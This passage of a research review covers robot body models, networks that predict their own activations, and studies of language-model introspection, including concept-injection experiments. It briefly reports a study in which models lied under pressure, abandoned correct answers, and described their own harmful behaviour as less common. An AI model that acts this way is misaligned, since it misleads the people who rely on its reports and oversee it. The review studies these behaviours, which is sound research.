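3. Search for a movement for which the candidates predict the most different tilts.
4. Make that movement, record the tilt and revise the candidates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the robot has made 16 movements, then keep the most accurate model.
6. Use that model to find a way of walking in simulation, and try it on the real robot.

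The third step makes each movement as informative as possible. Suppose two candidates differ only in the length of the left leg, which is 10 cm in one and 5 cm in the other. Moving the right leg may reveal nothing about which is correct. Pushing down with the left leg should tilt the robot further if that leg is longer, so the result will count against one of them.

The robot found the correct arrangement of its parts in 13 of 30 runs. Two versions that moved at random found it in 7 and 8 runs, using the same number of movements and similar amounts of computing. The experimenters then removed the lower part of one leg, and the robot restarted the procedure from its best earlier model. Its estimates of the damaged leg's length were off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the two random versions. With an updated model, it found a different gait and moved forward again.

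All three versions had a self-model, so these figures measure the benefit of choosing informative movements, not of having a self-model. The argument for the self-model is that robots without one need hundreds or thousands of physical tests to recover by trial and error. The Cornell robot also had an easier task after the damage than before, because the experimenters fixed the arrangement of its parts and let it revise only their sizes.

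A robot can also recover without working out what has broken. A later algorithm, tested on a six-legged robot, keeps the old body model and looks for gaits that work as well in reality as in the model. These gaits tend not to use the broken parts.

Another option is to adapt the robot's controller without a body model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) says this can work very well for a well-defined task. But such methods often assume that the damaged robot still moves much like the simulated one. Learning a new self-model can take a lot of data but can handle much larger changes. A body model can also let the robot sense its own position, which an adapted controller doesn't do.

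### Learning a body model from pictures

Hod Lipson, one of the Cornell roboticists, later worked at Columbia University on robots that learn body models from cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) placed five depth cameras around a robot arm and recorded it in 7,888 random poses. They used most of the recordings to train a neural network that estimates how far any point in space is from the arm's surface, given the arm's joint angles. This lets the robot check a planned movement for collisions before making it. In simulation, 92 of the system's 95 plans for reaching a target around an obstacle avoided a collision.

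To detect damage, the system compares its predicted body with the body in the camera images. If the gap is much larger than before, it searches for the joint angles that best explain the images. When the experimenters disconnected a motor, the search kept returning about 90° for that joint, whatever angle the system had commanded, so the motor was the likely fault. When they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the search returned the commanded angles but the shape still differed from the prediction, which pointed to a change in the body itself.

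The network needed 50 new recordings and about eight minutes of training to update its model of the arm. Chen and colleagues call this recovery, but they measured how well the new model matched the arm, not whether the arm could do its earlier tasks again. They also considered only two kinds of change, one at a time. The method relies on five external cameras, which a robot that moves around can't easily take with it.

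In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) solved the camera problem with a single camera on a four-legged robot. Their self-model takes five recent images and a possible motor command, and predicts how the robot's position and orientation will change. At each step, the robot predicts the results of about 100 commands and chooses the command with the best one.

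They then replaced one of its legs with a broken one. With the old self-model, the robot veered to the right when it tried to walk forward. A second network, which estimates from the pictures how the robot has actually moved, showed that the predictions were wrong. The robot made random movements for about 30 minutes and used the second network's estimates to retrain its self-model, after which it could walk forward again. This is better evidence of recovery because the robot regained a useful skill. But Hu and colleagues didn't compare retraining the self-model with adapting the controller directly for the same 30 minutes.

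Their robot also kept walking on a checkerboard floor it had never seen and on carpet covered with slippery scraps of paper. It did better than versions that used a motion sensor instead of the camera or had no sensor input. However, the comparisons used only three trials per method, and they tested the value of vision more than that of a self-model, since the versions without the camera still had a learned model of the body.

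Body models that depend on vision can be vulnerable to noise. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) examines FFKSM, a later body model from Lipson's group that learns from clean outlines of the robot against a white background. The researchers added a separate step that removes noise and picks out the robot, to make the model work in cluttered and noisy scenes. In this case, better perception makes the self-model more robust, not the other way round.

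A body model can also match pictures well and still be wrong about how the robot moves. To avoid this, Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, use pictures to learn what a robot looks like but measure the position of its hand separately to find the axes of its joints. On a real arm, their model predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 mm. The standard model was off by 11.7 mm, even after calibration. This gain in accuracy doesn't show how well the arm would cope with damage.

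### Faults in the body and faults in perception

A body model is first-order, so a robot can represent that it has a short leg without representing its own representations. But body models show that a machine can keep a lasting model of part of itself, detect when the model's predictions fail, collect new evidence and correct the model. A machine that models its own perception would need to do the same, but also to account for the possibility that the evidence itself is misleading.

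The Cornell robot came closest to this. Its candidate models tended to disagree more when they were less accurate (a correlation of 0.43). The robot couldn't measure their accuracy directly, so it used their disagreement to decide how to move next. This disagreement gave it a rough signal of how far to trust its beliefs about its own body. That signal is about a representation, although it might track only one source of error, since candidates that all shared a mistake could agree and still be wrong.

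A body model isn't enough for a robot with a camera when its perception might be at fault. When Hu and colleagues' robot moves differently from its predictions, it retrains its body model, which was the right response to a broken leg. But if someone knocked the camera sideways, the robot might appear to veer off while walking straight, and retraining could then teach it to change a gait that had nothing wrong with it. To choose the right repair, the robot would need to represent both the possibility that its leg is broken and the possibility that its view is misleading, and find evidence that separates them, perhaps from a motion sensor. None of the teams that tested robots with cameras damaged the camera and the leg in separate trials to see whether a robot could distinguish the two faults.

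## What happens when a network is trained to observe or predict its own activations?

Training a network to predict its own activations can make it simpler, but the main experiment on this did not test whether it also makes the network more robust to noise or damage. A network's activations reflect far more of its processing than an attention schema or a body model does, so a second network that reads them, or an extra output that predicts them, might learn a lot about how first-order representations go wrong.

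### A network that reads another network's states

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on an English and an Italian family tree. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Maria" and "wife", it had to name the relative. Some of its hidden units came to respond to nationality, although nationality was never part of the input. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) use this example in *Consciousness and metarepresentation* to argue that a network can be sensitive to nationality without having access to the fact that it is. They propose adding a second network that takes the first network's hidden activations as input.

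Cleeremans and colleagues built two versions of a system made of two networks. In one version, the first network learned to recognise ten digits, using 20 input units, 5 hidden units and 10 output units. The second network received the activations of the 5 hidden units and had to reproduce those of all 35 units. After 50 to 100 rounds of training, the second network had cut its error by a larger proportion than the first had. They conclude that the hidden units contained information that the first network couldn't yet use.

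The task was easier than it sounds. The second network received 5 of the 35 values directly, and the first network calculated 10 more from those 5. There were also only ten digits, so the second network had ten patterns to learn at any stage.

In the other version, the second network had to bet on whether the first network's answer was right. A bet was good if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. Early in training, the first network got most digits wrong and the second mostly bet low, so most of the bets were good. The bets then got worse until about the 40th round, when they were no better than chance, and improved again as the second network began to bet high.

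A second network could produce the same curve using only the first network's accuracy. Always betting low gives 90% good bets when the first network is right 10% of the time, and always betting high does equally well when it is right 90% of the time. At the 40th round, the first network was right half the time, so no fixed bet could beat chance. The second network did no better than chance at that point, whereas a network that could distinguish right answers from wrong ones would have.

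Neither version could make digit recognition more robust, because the second network sent nothing back to the first. Cleeremans and colleagues intended the design as a sketch of how a system might come to represent its own representations, and used it to support a theory of consciousness. According to the review *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, Pasquali and others later used the design to simulate blindsight, a gambling task and artificial grammar learning. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes MAPS, a version of the design for perception and for agents that learn from rewards, alone or in groups.

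Copying a state may also not be enough to represent it as a representation. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* argues that a higher-order representation should describe the process that turns sensory data into a first-order representation, for example through the joint pattern of its inputs and outputs. By that standard, a record of how a detector responds to umbrellas and coat stands is a better candidate for a higher-order representation than a copy of the detector's current activations.

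### Predicting one's own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, put both tasks in a single network. They gave a classifier extra outputs and trained it to predict some of its own hidden activations as well as the right category. Training minimises the combined loss

L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n) × (â − a)²

Here L_c is the classification loss, a is the n actual activations, and â is the predicted ones. The squared differences between them are summed over all n. The settings w_c and w_s determine how much each task counts.

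The network's weights affect both the predictions and the activations, so training can lower the self-prediction error by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Suppose a hidden unit's activation is 2 for half of the pictures and 4 for the rest, and the network always predicts 3. The average squared error is 1. If training halves the weights leading into that unit, its activations become 1 and 2. A constant prediction of 1.5 then has an error of 0.25, although the network is no better at predicting which pictures produce which activation.

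Premakumar and colleagues hypothesised that self-prediction would make networks simpler, and so act as a kind of *regularisation*, a general name for training methods that discourage needlessly complicated solutions. One of their two measures of simplicity was the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a narrow spread means that more weights are close to zero and have little effect.

The second measure, the *local learning coefficient* λ, roughly measures how many weights matter near the trained solution. It is defined using the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks about in proportion to ε^λ. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight can change freely and the area shrinks only with the square root of ε, so λ is ½. In simple cases like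 these, λ is half the number of weights that matter.

They trained every variant ten times and removed the extra outputs before measuring complexity, so that they were comparing networks with identical structures.

| Task | Spread of final weights | Local learning coefficient | Accuracy on the main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Narrower, usually more so with more emphasis on self-prediction | Lower, and lower still with more emphasis, except where training failed | Little change, except where training failed |
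| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Narrower, but with no steady trend | Lower, and lower still with more emphasis | No improvement |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | Narrower, and more so with more emphasis | Lower, and lower still with more emphasis | Slightly higher |

The MNIST experiments used networks with 64, 128, 256 or 512 hidden units and five levels of emphasis on self-prediction. Training failed for the 64- and 128-unit networks at the two highest levels. These networks became much worse at recognising digits, and their coefficients were meaningless because training hadn't settled at a minimum. Too much emphasis on self-prediction can evidently interfere with the main task.

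The coefficient is hard to estimate. The estimation method repeatedly nudges the weights and records how the loss changes, and Premakumar and colleagues chose its settings partly by judging whether the curves looked right. The steady decline in all three tasks is therefore more convincing than the size of any one difference.

### Is it self-modelling or ordinary regularisation?

A simpler method, such as *weight decay*, which pushes all weights towards zero, might have had the same effect. *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the team's post about the work, argues that self-prediction is different. Weight decay ignores the data, whereas the push from self-prediction depends on the activations that the data produce.

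A commenter on the post replied that activation regularisation, which penalises large activations directly, also depends on the data. If a network always predicted that its activations were zero, training could reduce the prediction error only by shrinking them. The result would be an indirect form of activation regularisation, though it would look like self-modelling.

The team's own formula gives this objection more force. In the MNIST networks, the final layer receives the same activations it has to predict. If W is the matrix of weights that makes the prediction, and we ignore constant terms, the loss is

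‖Wa − a‖² = ‖Ea‖², where E = W − I

and I is the identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged. If W is zero, the loss is ‖a‖², which is exactly activation regularisation. If W is the identity, the loss is zero whatever the activations are, so there is no pressure to simplify them. Networks usually start training with small weights, so self-prediction probably begins as something close to activation regularisation and fades as the predictions improve. In that case, the simplifying pressure comes from the self-model's errors.

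The team reports that W moved towards the identity matrix without reaching it. But W can predict perfectly without equalling the identity. For example, if two hidden units always have the same activation, the network can predict each from the other. So the distance between W and the identity doesn't show how good the self-model was, and the paper reports accuracy only for the main task.

Other results are harder to explain by shrinkage alone. With smaller activations, a classifier needs larger final weights to produce the same scores, yet the final weights became narrower, though the networks may have produced less extreme scores, which could leave accuracy unchanged. The team also saw similar effects when the networks predicted earlier layers, which the final layer can't just copy. On CIFAR-10, self-prediction made the networks simpler even though all of them trained on randomly rotated,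 shifted and flipped pictures, which already regularises them.

Another commenter suggested that the networks had more capacity than they needed, and that self-prediction used up the excess that would otherwise have gone into overfitting. This would explain why the smallest networks failed. It also implies that harder tasks would leave less spare capacity for self-prediction, so the benefit might disappear in networks already near their limits.

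Two controls would help separate these explanations. The first, which the team agreed to try, is to penalise activations directly and see whether the network becomes equally simple. The second is to have the classifier predict the activations of another, frozen network. This would use similar capacity, but training couldn't make the targets easier to predict. If only self-prediction simplified the classifier, the explanation would have to involve the network changing its own activations.

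### Does a simpler network cope better with noise?

Premakumar and colleagues tested their networks on new examples from the same datasets, without adding noise or corrupting the input. The team's post suggests that self-modelling "might naturally lead to more robust and generalizable models", but they have not shown this. A simple network can still fail when its input is degraded. For example, a network that recognises umbrellas by a single curved edge might need few weights but fail whenever something hides that edge.

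The local learning coefficient is more relevant to damaged weights than to noisy pictures, because it concerns changes to the weights. Even for damaged weights, it measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks, not how large that region is for a given amount of damage. A direct test would be to disturb the weights at random, as Jacobson and colleagues did, and check whether the self-predicting networks lost less accuracy.

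Premakumar and colleagues expect the main benefits to be social, since a network that has become easy to predict through training should also be easier for others to predict. They didn't test this either, though Farrell and colleagues' later results with attention schemas are consistent with it.

Work that doesn't involve self-models offers some support for a link between predictable representations and robustness. *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (2024) trains a network so that its representation of a moving scene follows a nearly straight path, which makes the next step easy to extrapolate. The network was trained on clean sequences and tested against random noise, deliberate attacks and 18 kinds of corruption. But these representations are predictable over time, whereas Premakumar and colleagues' networks predict activations from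 the same moment. If predictability is what helps, a network can gain it from a suitable training objective without a self-model.

The self-predicting network doesn't fit the definition of a self-model very well, because nothing in the network uses the predictions. The experimenters could remove the outputs that make them without affecting the classifier. As in Parikh and colleagues' denoising method, the extra task changes how the perceptual system develops but doesn't correct it afterward.

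### Using gradients to reconsider an answer

Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Introspective Learning*, did test a network's use of its own states on corrupted pictures. Their method asks why the network chose one category rather than another. If it classifies a bird as a spoonbill, the method measures how its weights would have to change for it to answer "flamingo", "crane" and so on. This measure is the *gradient*, which training normally uses to adjust the weights. Here, the weights stay as they are and the gradient serves as information:

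1. Run a trained classifier on a picture.
2. Calculate the gradients of its final layer for all the possible categories. An approximation makes this possible in one pass.
3. Feed these gradients into a small second network, which gives the final answer.

Both stages used the clean CIFAR-10 training images. The tests used images with 19 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity.

The second stage made the classifier more robust without making it more accurate on clean pictures. For ResNet-18, the smallest classifier tested, the second stage raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 67.9% to 71.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures was 91.0% without it and 90.9% with it. Across the networks tested, the second stage also reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted pictures, by 42% according to the paper's summary.

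It helped most with blur and similar distortions but did poorly with changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to using gradients from the last layer only, because earlier layers have already filtered out such low-level details.

They also added the second stage to classifiers that other methods had already made more robust.

| First stage | Accuracy on corrupted pictures, alone | With the second stage |
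|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 67.9% | 71.4% |
| Denoising | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| Training on deliberately attacked pictures | 68.0% | 70.9% |
| SimCLR (learns by comparing altered copies of pictures) | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| Training with noise | 76.9% | 78.0% |
| AugMix (trains on mixtures of altered pictures) | 89.85% | 89.89% |

The second stage added almost nothing to the accuracy of the best method, AugMix. The AugMix result comes from a different and larger kind of network, which may explain part of its high score. Still, an engineer who could retrain the classifier would have gained much more from better training than from the second stage. However, the second stage cut AugMix's calibration error by 43%, which could matter for a robot that has to decide when to ask for help.

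The method had mixed results in detecting unfamiliar input. Using a detector called ODIN, Prabhushankar and AlRegib set the threshold so that the system accepted 95% of familiar pictures, then measured the share of unfamiliar ones it also accepted. The second stage cut that share from 52% to 9% for pictures of textures, but raised it from 7% to 24% for one set of ordinary scenes, which look more like the training pictures.

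The gradients probably gave the second stage no new information. The gradient for each weight in a final layer is the activation entering that weight multiplied by a number that depends on the network's output scores. The second stage for ResNet-18 received 640 values, all computed from 64 activations and ten scores, and the scores are themselves computed from the activations. By the data-processing inequality, the gradients can't contain more information about the picture than those activations do, though they may present it in a form that is easier to use. Comparing the method with a second stage of similar size that receives the 64 activations directly would test this.

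There is a strong case here that the self-model is just a few more layers of perception. The second stage learns the same categories from the same labelled pictures, and its output replaces the first stage's answer. It doesn't keep a record of how often the first stage mistakes cranes for flamingos. Prabhushankar and AlRegib also warn that the second stage can reinforce the first network's biases, because everything it receives comes from that network. Their version is also impractical for large sets of categories, because the number of gradients grows with the number of categories.

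### Learning from experiments on oneself

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) tried a different kind of self-model, using *self-interventional learning*. A system switches off parts of itself, measures how much its output changes, and learns to predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried. Predicting these effects is closer to representing a process than copying activations is.

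Switching off one part at a time isn't enough. Suppose either of two parts can do the same job. Losing one has almost no effect, so each looks unimportant, but losing both is serious. If C is the size of the change in the output, the interaction between parts i and j is

J = C(both off) − C(only i off) − C(only j off)

If J is large and positive, each part can compensate for the loss of the other. If J is negative, the parts work only as a pair, so once one is lost, losing the other does little further harm.

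Tomaszewski built an artificial system of 24 parts whose roles the learner didn't know. Some parts were critical, some were backups for each other, some worked only in pairs and some hardly mattered. The self-model was a separate statistical program, so strictly speaking it was the larger system that learned about the network. For each kind of test, he set the main hypotheses before running it on 20 or 30 new versions of the system.

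The self-model's average error on untried pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015 as the number of switched-off pairs in its training data rose from 4 to 56. To check that it was learning about particular parts, Tomaszewski trained a control model on the same data with the results shuffled among the pairs. The control's error was 0.074, compared with 0.014 for the real self-model. Choosing experiments by a rule meant to find informative pairs worked no better than choosing them at random.

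The self-model was good at finding backups but failed to find parts that work only in pairs. It was also often less accurate than adding up the separate effects of the two parts. In one experiment, addition had an average error of 0.004 on untried pairs and the self-model 0.027, because most parts didn't interact. On pairs chosen because they did interact, addition had an error of 0.054 and the self-model 0.028. But a learned model that had seen only single parts switched off had a lower error still on those pairs, 0.021, so the advantage over addition didn't come from experience with pairs.

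In each test, the system then had to use what it had learned to choose which one of six pairs to switch off, aiming to disturb the output as little as possible. A score of 0 means it made the best choice, and 1 means it made the worst.

| Pairs that the test focused on | Self-model | Adding the separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Backups for each other | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Parts that work only as a pair | 0.56 | 0.52 |
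| Ordinary pairs | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.29 |

A control system had the same self-model but ignored it and chose at random. It scored 0.38, so using the self-model clearly helped. The difference between the self-model and simple addition could be due to chance. Using whichever method was better for each kind of test would have given an average of 0.18, but the system would have had to identify the kind of test first.

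Tomaszewski also tested robustness to damage in image classifiers. After normal training, the system could repair itself at seven points by duplicating a part and adjusting the copy, without labels. At each point, it tried four possible repairs. One version kept the best of the four. The other learned to predict how much protection a repair would give, so it could also choose repairs it hadn't tried. The final test switched off groups of units in ways that neither version had practised on.

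On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the damaged classifier was 0.5 percentage points more accurate when the self-model's predictions guided the choice of repair than with the best repair already tried. Over 82 runs with a different network on CIFAR-10, the difference was only 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The self-model's predictions still tracked how much the repairs helped (a rank correlation of about 0.69), but they didn't lead to better choices than trying a few repairs and keeping the best.

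Dropout did much better than either version on CIFAR-10. It switches off random units during training, which forces the network to spread its work across many of them. A network trained this way was 4.4 percentage points more accurate after damage than the one that used the self-model. Dropout had an advantage because its training resembles the damage in the test, but it is also simple and adds little computation. It is therefore the better first choice for an engineer who can train the network from the start. Self-repair might still be useful for a network that someone else has already trained, because it needs no labelled pictures, though it needs access to the weights.

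## Can language models use knowledge of their own states to avoid or correct errors?

Language models can sometimes predict their own mistakes or detect changes to their activations, but there is little evidence that these abilities help them give better answers. Unlike the networks trained to predict their own activations, language models can also assess themselves in words, such as "I'm not sure about this." People can easily mistake a fluent self-assessment for evidence that the model has access to its own state.

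A model might predict whether its answer is right, detect that something has disturbed its internal states, or use either kind of information to correct its output. Only correcting the output makes the model itself more robust. A model that flags all its mistakes without correcting them is as inaccurate as before, although a person or another program could act on the warnings.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

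In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models could predict, before answering a factual question, whether they would get it right, and whether a model predicted its own knowledge better than another model did. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, for models at about the level of GPT-3, as mixed but generally positive.

Later work achieved good calibration without finding that models have an advantage in judging their own answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a predictor that learns from records of past answers. Its expected calibration error was at most 2 percentage points. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did.

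Good calibration isn't enough for deciding when to withhold an answer. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to withhold one answer rather than another. Now suppose it reports 90% on half the questions and 50% on the rest, and both figures are accurate. If it answers only the first half, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 70% to 90%, but it leaves the other half unanswered and corrects none of the errors it would have made there.

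A model may still contain some information about its own correctness that is unavailable from outside it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained small classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would answer a question correctly. They compared these with classifiers that read a different model's hidden states for the same question. Overall, the classifiers that read the model's own states had no clear advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a classifier could do well just by detecting which questions were hard for models in general.

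Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which grew in the later layers, but still gave none in mathematics. They suggest that the difference reflects whether a particular model has retrieved a fact from memory. The classifiers are separate from the model, so the result shows that the information exists, but not that the model uses it.

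### Does a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

A model has *privileged access* to itself if it can use information about itself that an outside observer can't. Binder and colleagues tested for this by training two models to predict the behaviour of one of them, using the same examples of that behaviour. If that model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the other model does.

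Some questions were about simple properties of the model's short answers. For example, what would be the second character of the model's continuation of "Near the summits of Mount"? If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions were about whether the model would change its answer when a user challenged it.

| Prediction | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the outside model |
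|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B changes its answer when challenged | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted its own short answers better than the other model did, so a difference in capability can't explain the advantage. More training examples didn't close the gap. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

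Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their answer internally and then read off the property they were asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story. It would also limit the value of self-prediction for catching errors, because simulating a wrong answer would let a model predict what it will write, but not detect that it is wrong.

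Tests of more practical behaviour have been less favourable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models behaved in ways such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer, and asked the models to predict those rates in different situations. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.24 on average. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated more strongly with that behaviour (0.28), as did other models' predictions about themselves (0.35).

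The models seem to have a theory of how AI systems behave rather than a model of themselves. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller models did. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that it described harmful behaviour as less common. A robot that relied on such self-descriptions would therefore tend to be overconfident.

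*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison of self-trained and outside-trained models, this time having them predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, and found no privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models without special training and concluded that they could not introspect about their grammatical knowledge.

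By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model that gave the same answer. Singh and colleagues single out an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated preferences, such as how much a flat's ceiling height should count. They never showed the model the numbers, but its reports of them correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. The model might still have been recalling a fact about its preferences stored during training, rather than examining its decisions as it made them.

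The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Accurate reports that don't depend on the state

A model's self-report can be correct because the model learned a fact about itself in training, or because the input or its own earlier output reveals the answer. For example, a model can correctly say that it is a neural network without inspecting its activations.

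In an earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations as the models read short descriptions of right and wrong actions. Singh and colleagues showed that the models could have predicted these labels from the meaning of the descriptions alone. When Singh's team chose labels that still came from the activations but no longer matched the meaning, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always guessing the most common label.

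A model's output can reveal as much about its state as the model itself can report. Language models have a *temperature* setting, which controls how randomly they choose the next word. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had models write a sentence and then judge their own temperature. A strange sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, so the researchers also asked other models to judge the temperature from the same text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

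If a model reports low confidence only when a question looks difficult, it will miss an unusual failure on an easy question, just as a robot that tracks only darkness has no protection in fog.

### Judging one's own view of a picture

The closest match to the umbrella robot is a model that answers questions about pictures and rates how reliable its own vision is. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures with five levels of corruption. In one example, stronger blur made Claude's answers worse and lowered its stated confidence, but it remained too confident.

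A model might be responding only to the blur in a picture and not to its own mistakes. Comparing its responses to equally blurred pictures that it gets right and wrong would help show whether it detects its mistakes.

A single confidence score also doesn't show whether the model misread the picture or reasoned badly about it. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a way to train models to rate their confidence in each step separately. The paper found that the main cause of confident wrong answers was visual hallucination, in which the model relied on something that wasn't in the picture. These errors were therefore the hardest to flag, and they are also the kind that matter most to the umbrella robot.

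*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested how much these confidence scores depend on the model's written account of what it saw and how it reasoned. The researchers varied parts of this account and measured the change in the spread of scores. For an ordinary Qwen model, the vision score barely changed in about 64% to 73% of cases. After VL-Calibration's training, that share rose to between 70% and 79%.

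The vision score might still depend on the picture itself, so it could be related to the quality of perception. But a score that doesn't depend on the written account can't reflect an error that first appears there, such as calling a coat stand an umbrella.

A model's internal states may be a better guide to whether it is wrong than its stated confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) argues this after comparing the two in a pair of models given realistically degraded pictures. An engineer with access to the internal states could use them to decide when a robot that uses the model should look again.

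### Detecting an inserted concept

It is hard to check a report about an internal state when nobody knows what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got around this by putting a known concept into the model:

1. Record the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for similar prompts about other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
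2. Explain to the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations.
3. Add the vector to the activations in one layer, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.
4. Count a success only if the model reports the injection and names the concept, and does so before the word has appeared in its answer.

The last condition prevents the model from working out what happened by reading its own text. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The ordinary production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Injecting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

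In many of the failures, the injected concept affected the output without the model detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey also showed that changing a model's internal states can mislead it about its own behaviour. When he put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, the model later described it as an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional. A check that compares an output with earlier internal states can therefore fail if something has corrupted those states too.

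#### Replications in open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts in two large open models. In the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But both named the right concept at most about 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" in 74.8% of cases, whatever the researchers had injected.

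Some of the positive answers may not reflect detection. With one strong injection, Qwen also said in 29% of its coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that in the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models do detect something unusual but mostly guess what it is.

Whether a model reports an injected concept can depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a smaller Qwen model only during an earlier part of the conversation, then asked about it. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. After the model read a document explaining how it might detect an injection, the probabilities rose to 39.9% with one and 0.8% without. The signal was strong in the later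 layers but weakened just before the output, so a "no" doesn't mean that the model lacks the information. The same document made a Llama model less accurate, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another.

#### How the detection works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Gemma3-27B's detection of injections to two groups of internal features. One group responds to many kinds of injection and suppresses a second group, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". The model gained this ability only after its initial training, when developers trained it to prefer some answers to others. Before that, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

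Training can also hide a model's ability to detect its own internal states. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having such states, so they removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. The detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Those false alarms would matter outside the laboratory. At those rates, about 90% of the model's alarms would be correct if half of all answers involved a disturbance, as in many of these tests, but only about 8% would be correct if 1 answer in 100 did.

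*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar division in three smaller models asked to report which of ten words the researchers had disturbed. Components called gate heads affected whether the model reported a disturbance, and others called router heads affected which word it chose. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their undisturbed state, the model tended to report no disturbance, even though the router heads still carried the disturbed word's location. False alarms were much more common in this task, with average rates between 11% and 37% depending on the model.

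The models may be detecting only that something is unusual, so these results don't establish that they represent their activations as such. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injection in these trials, and they couldn't reliably tell the prompts from injections when given both options.

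An alarm that doesn't identify the type of error could still be useful to an engineer, but it wouldn't show which repair to choose. The right repair is to ignore part of the text if the prompt is misleading, or to run the model again if its activations were disturbed.

### Returning to the task after a disturbance

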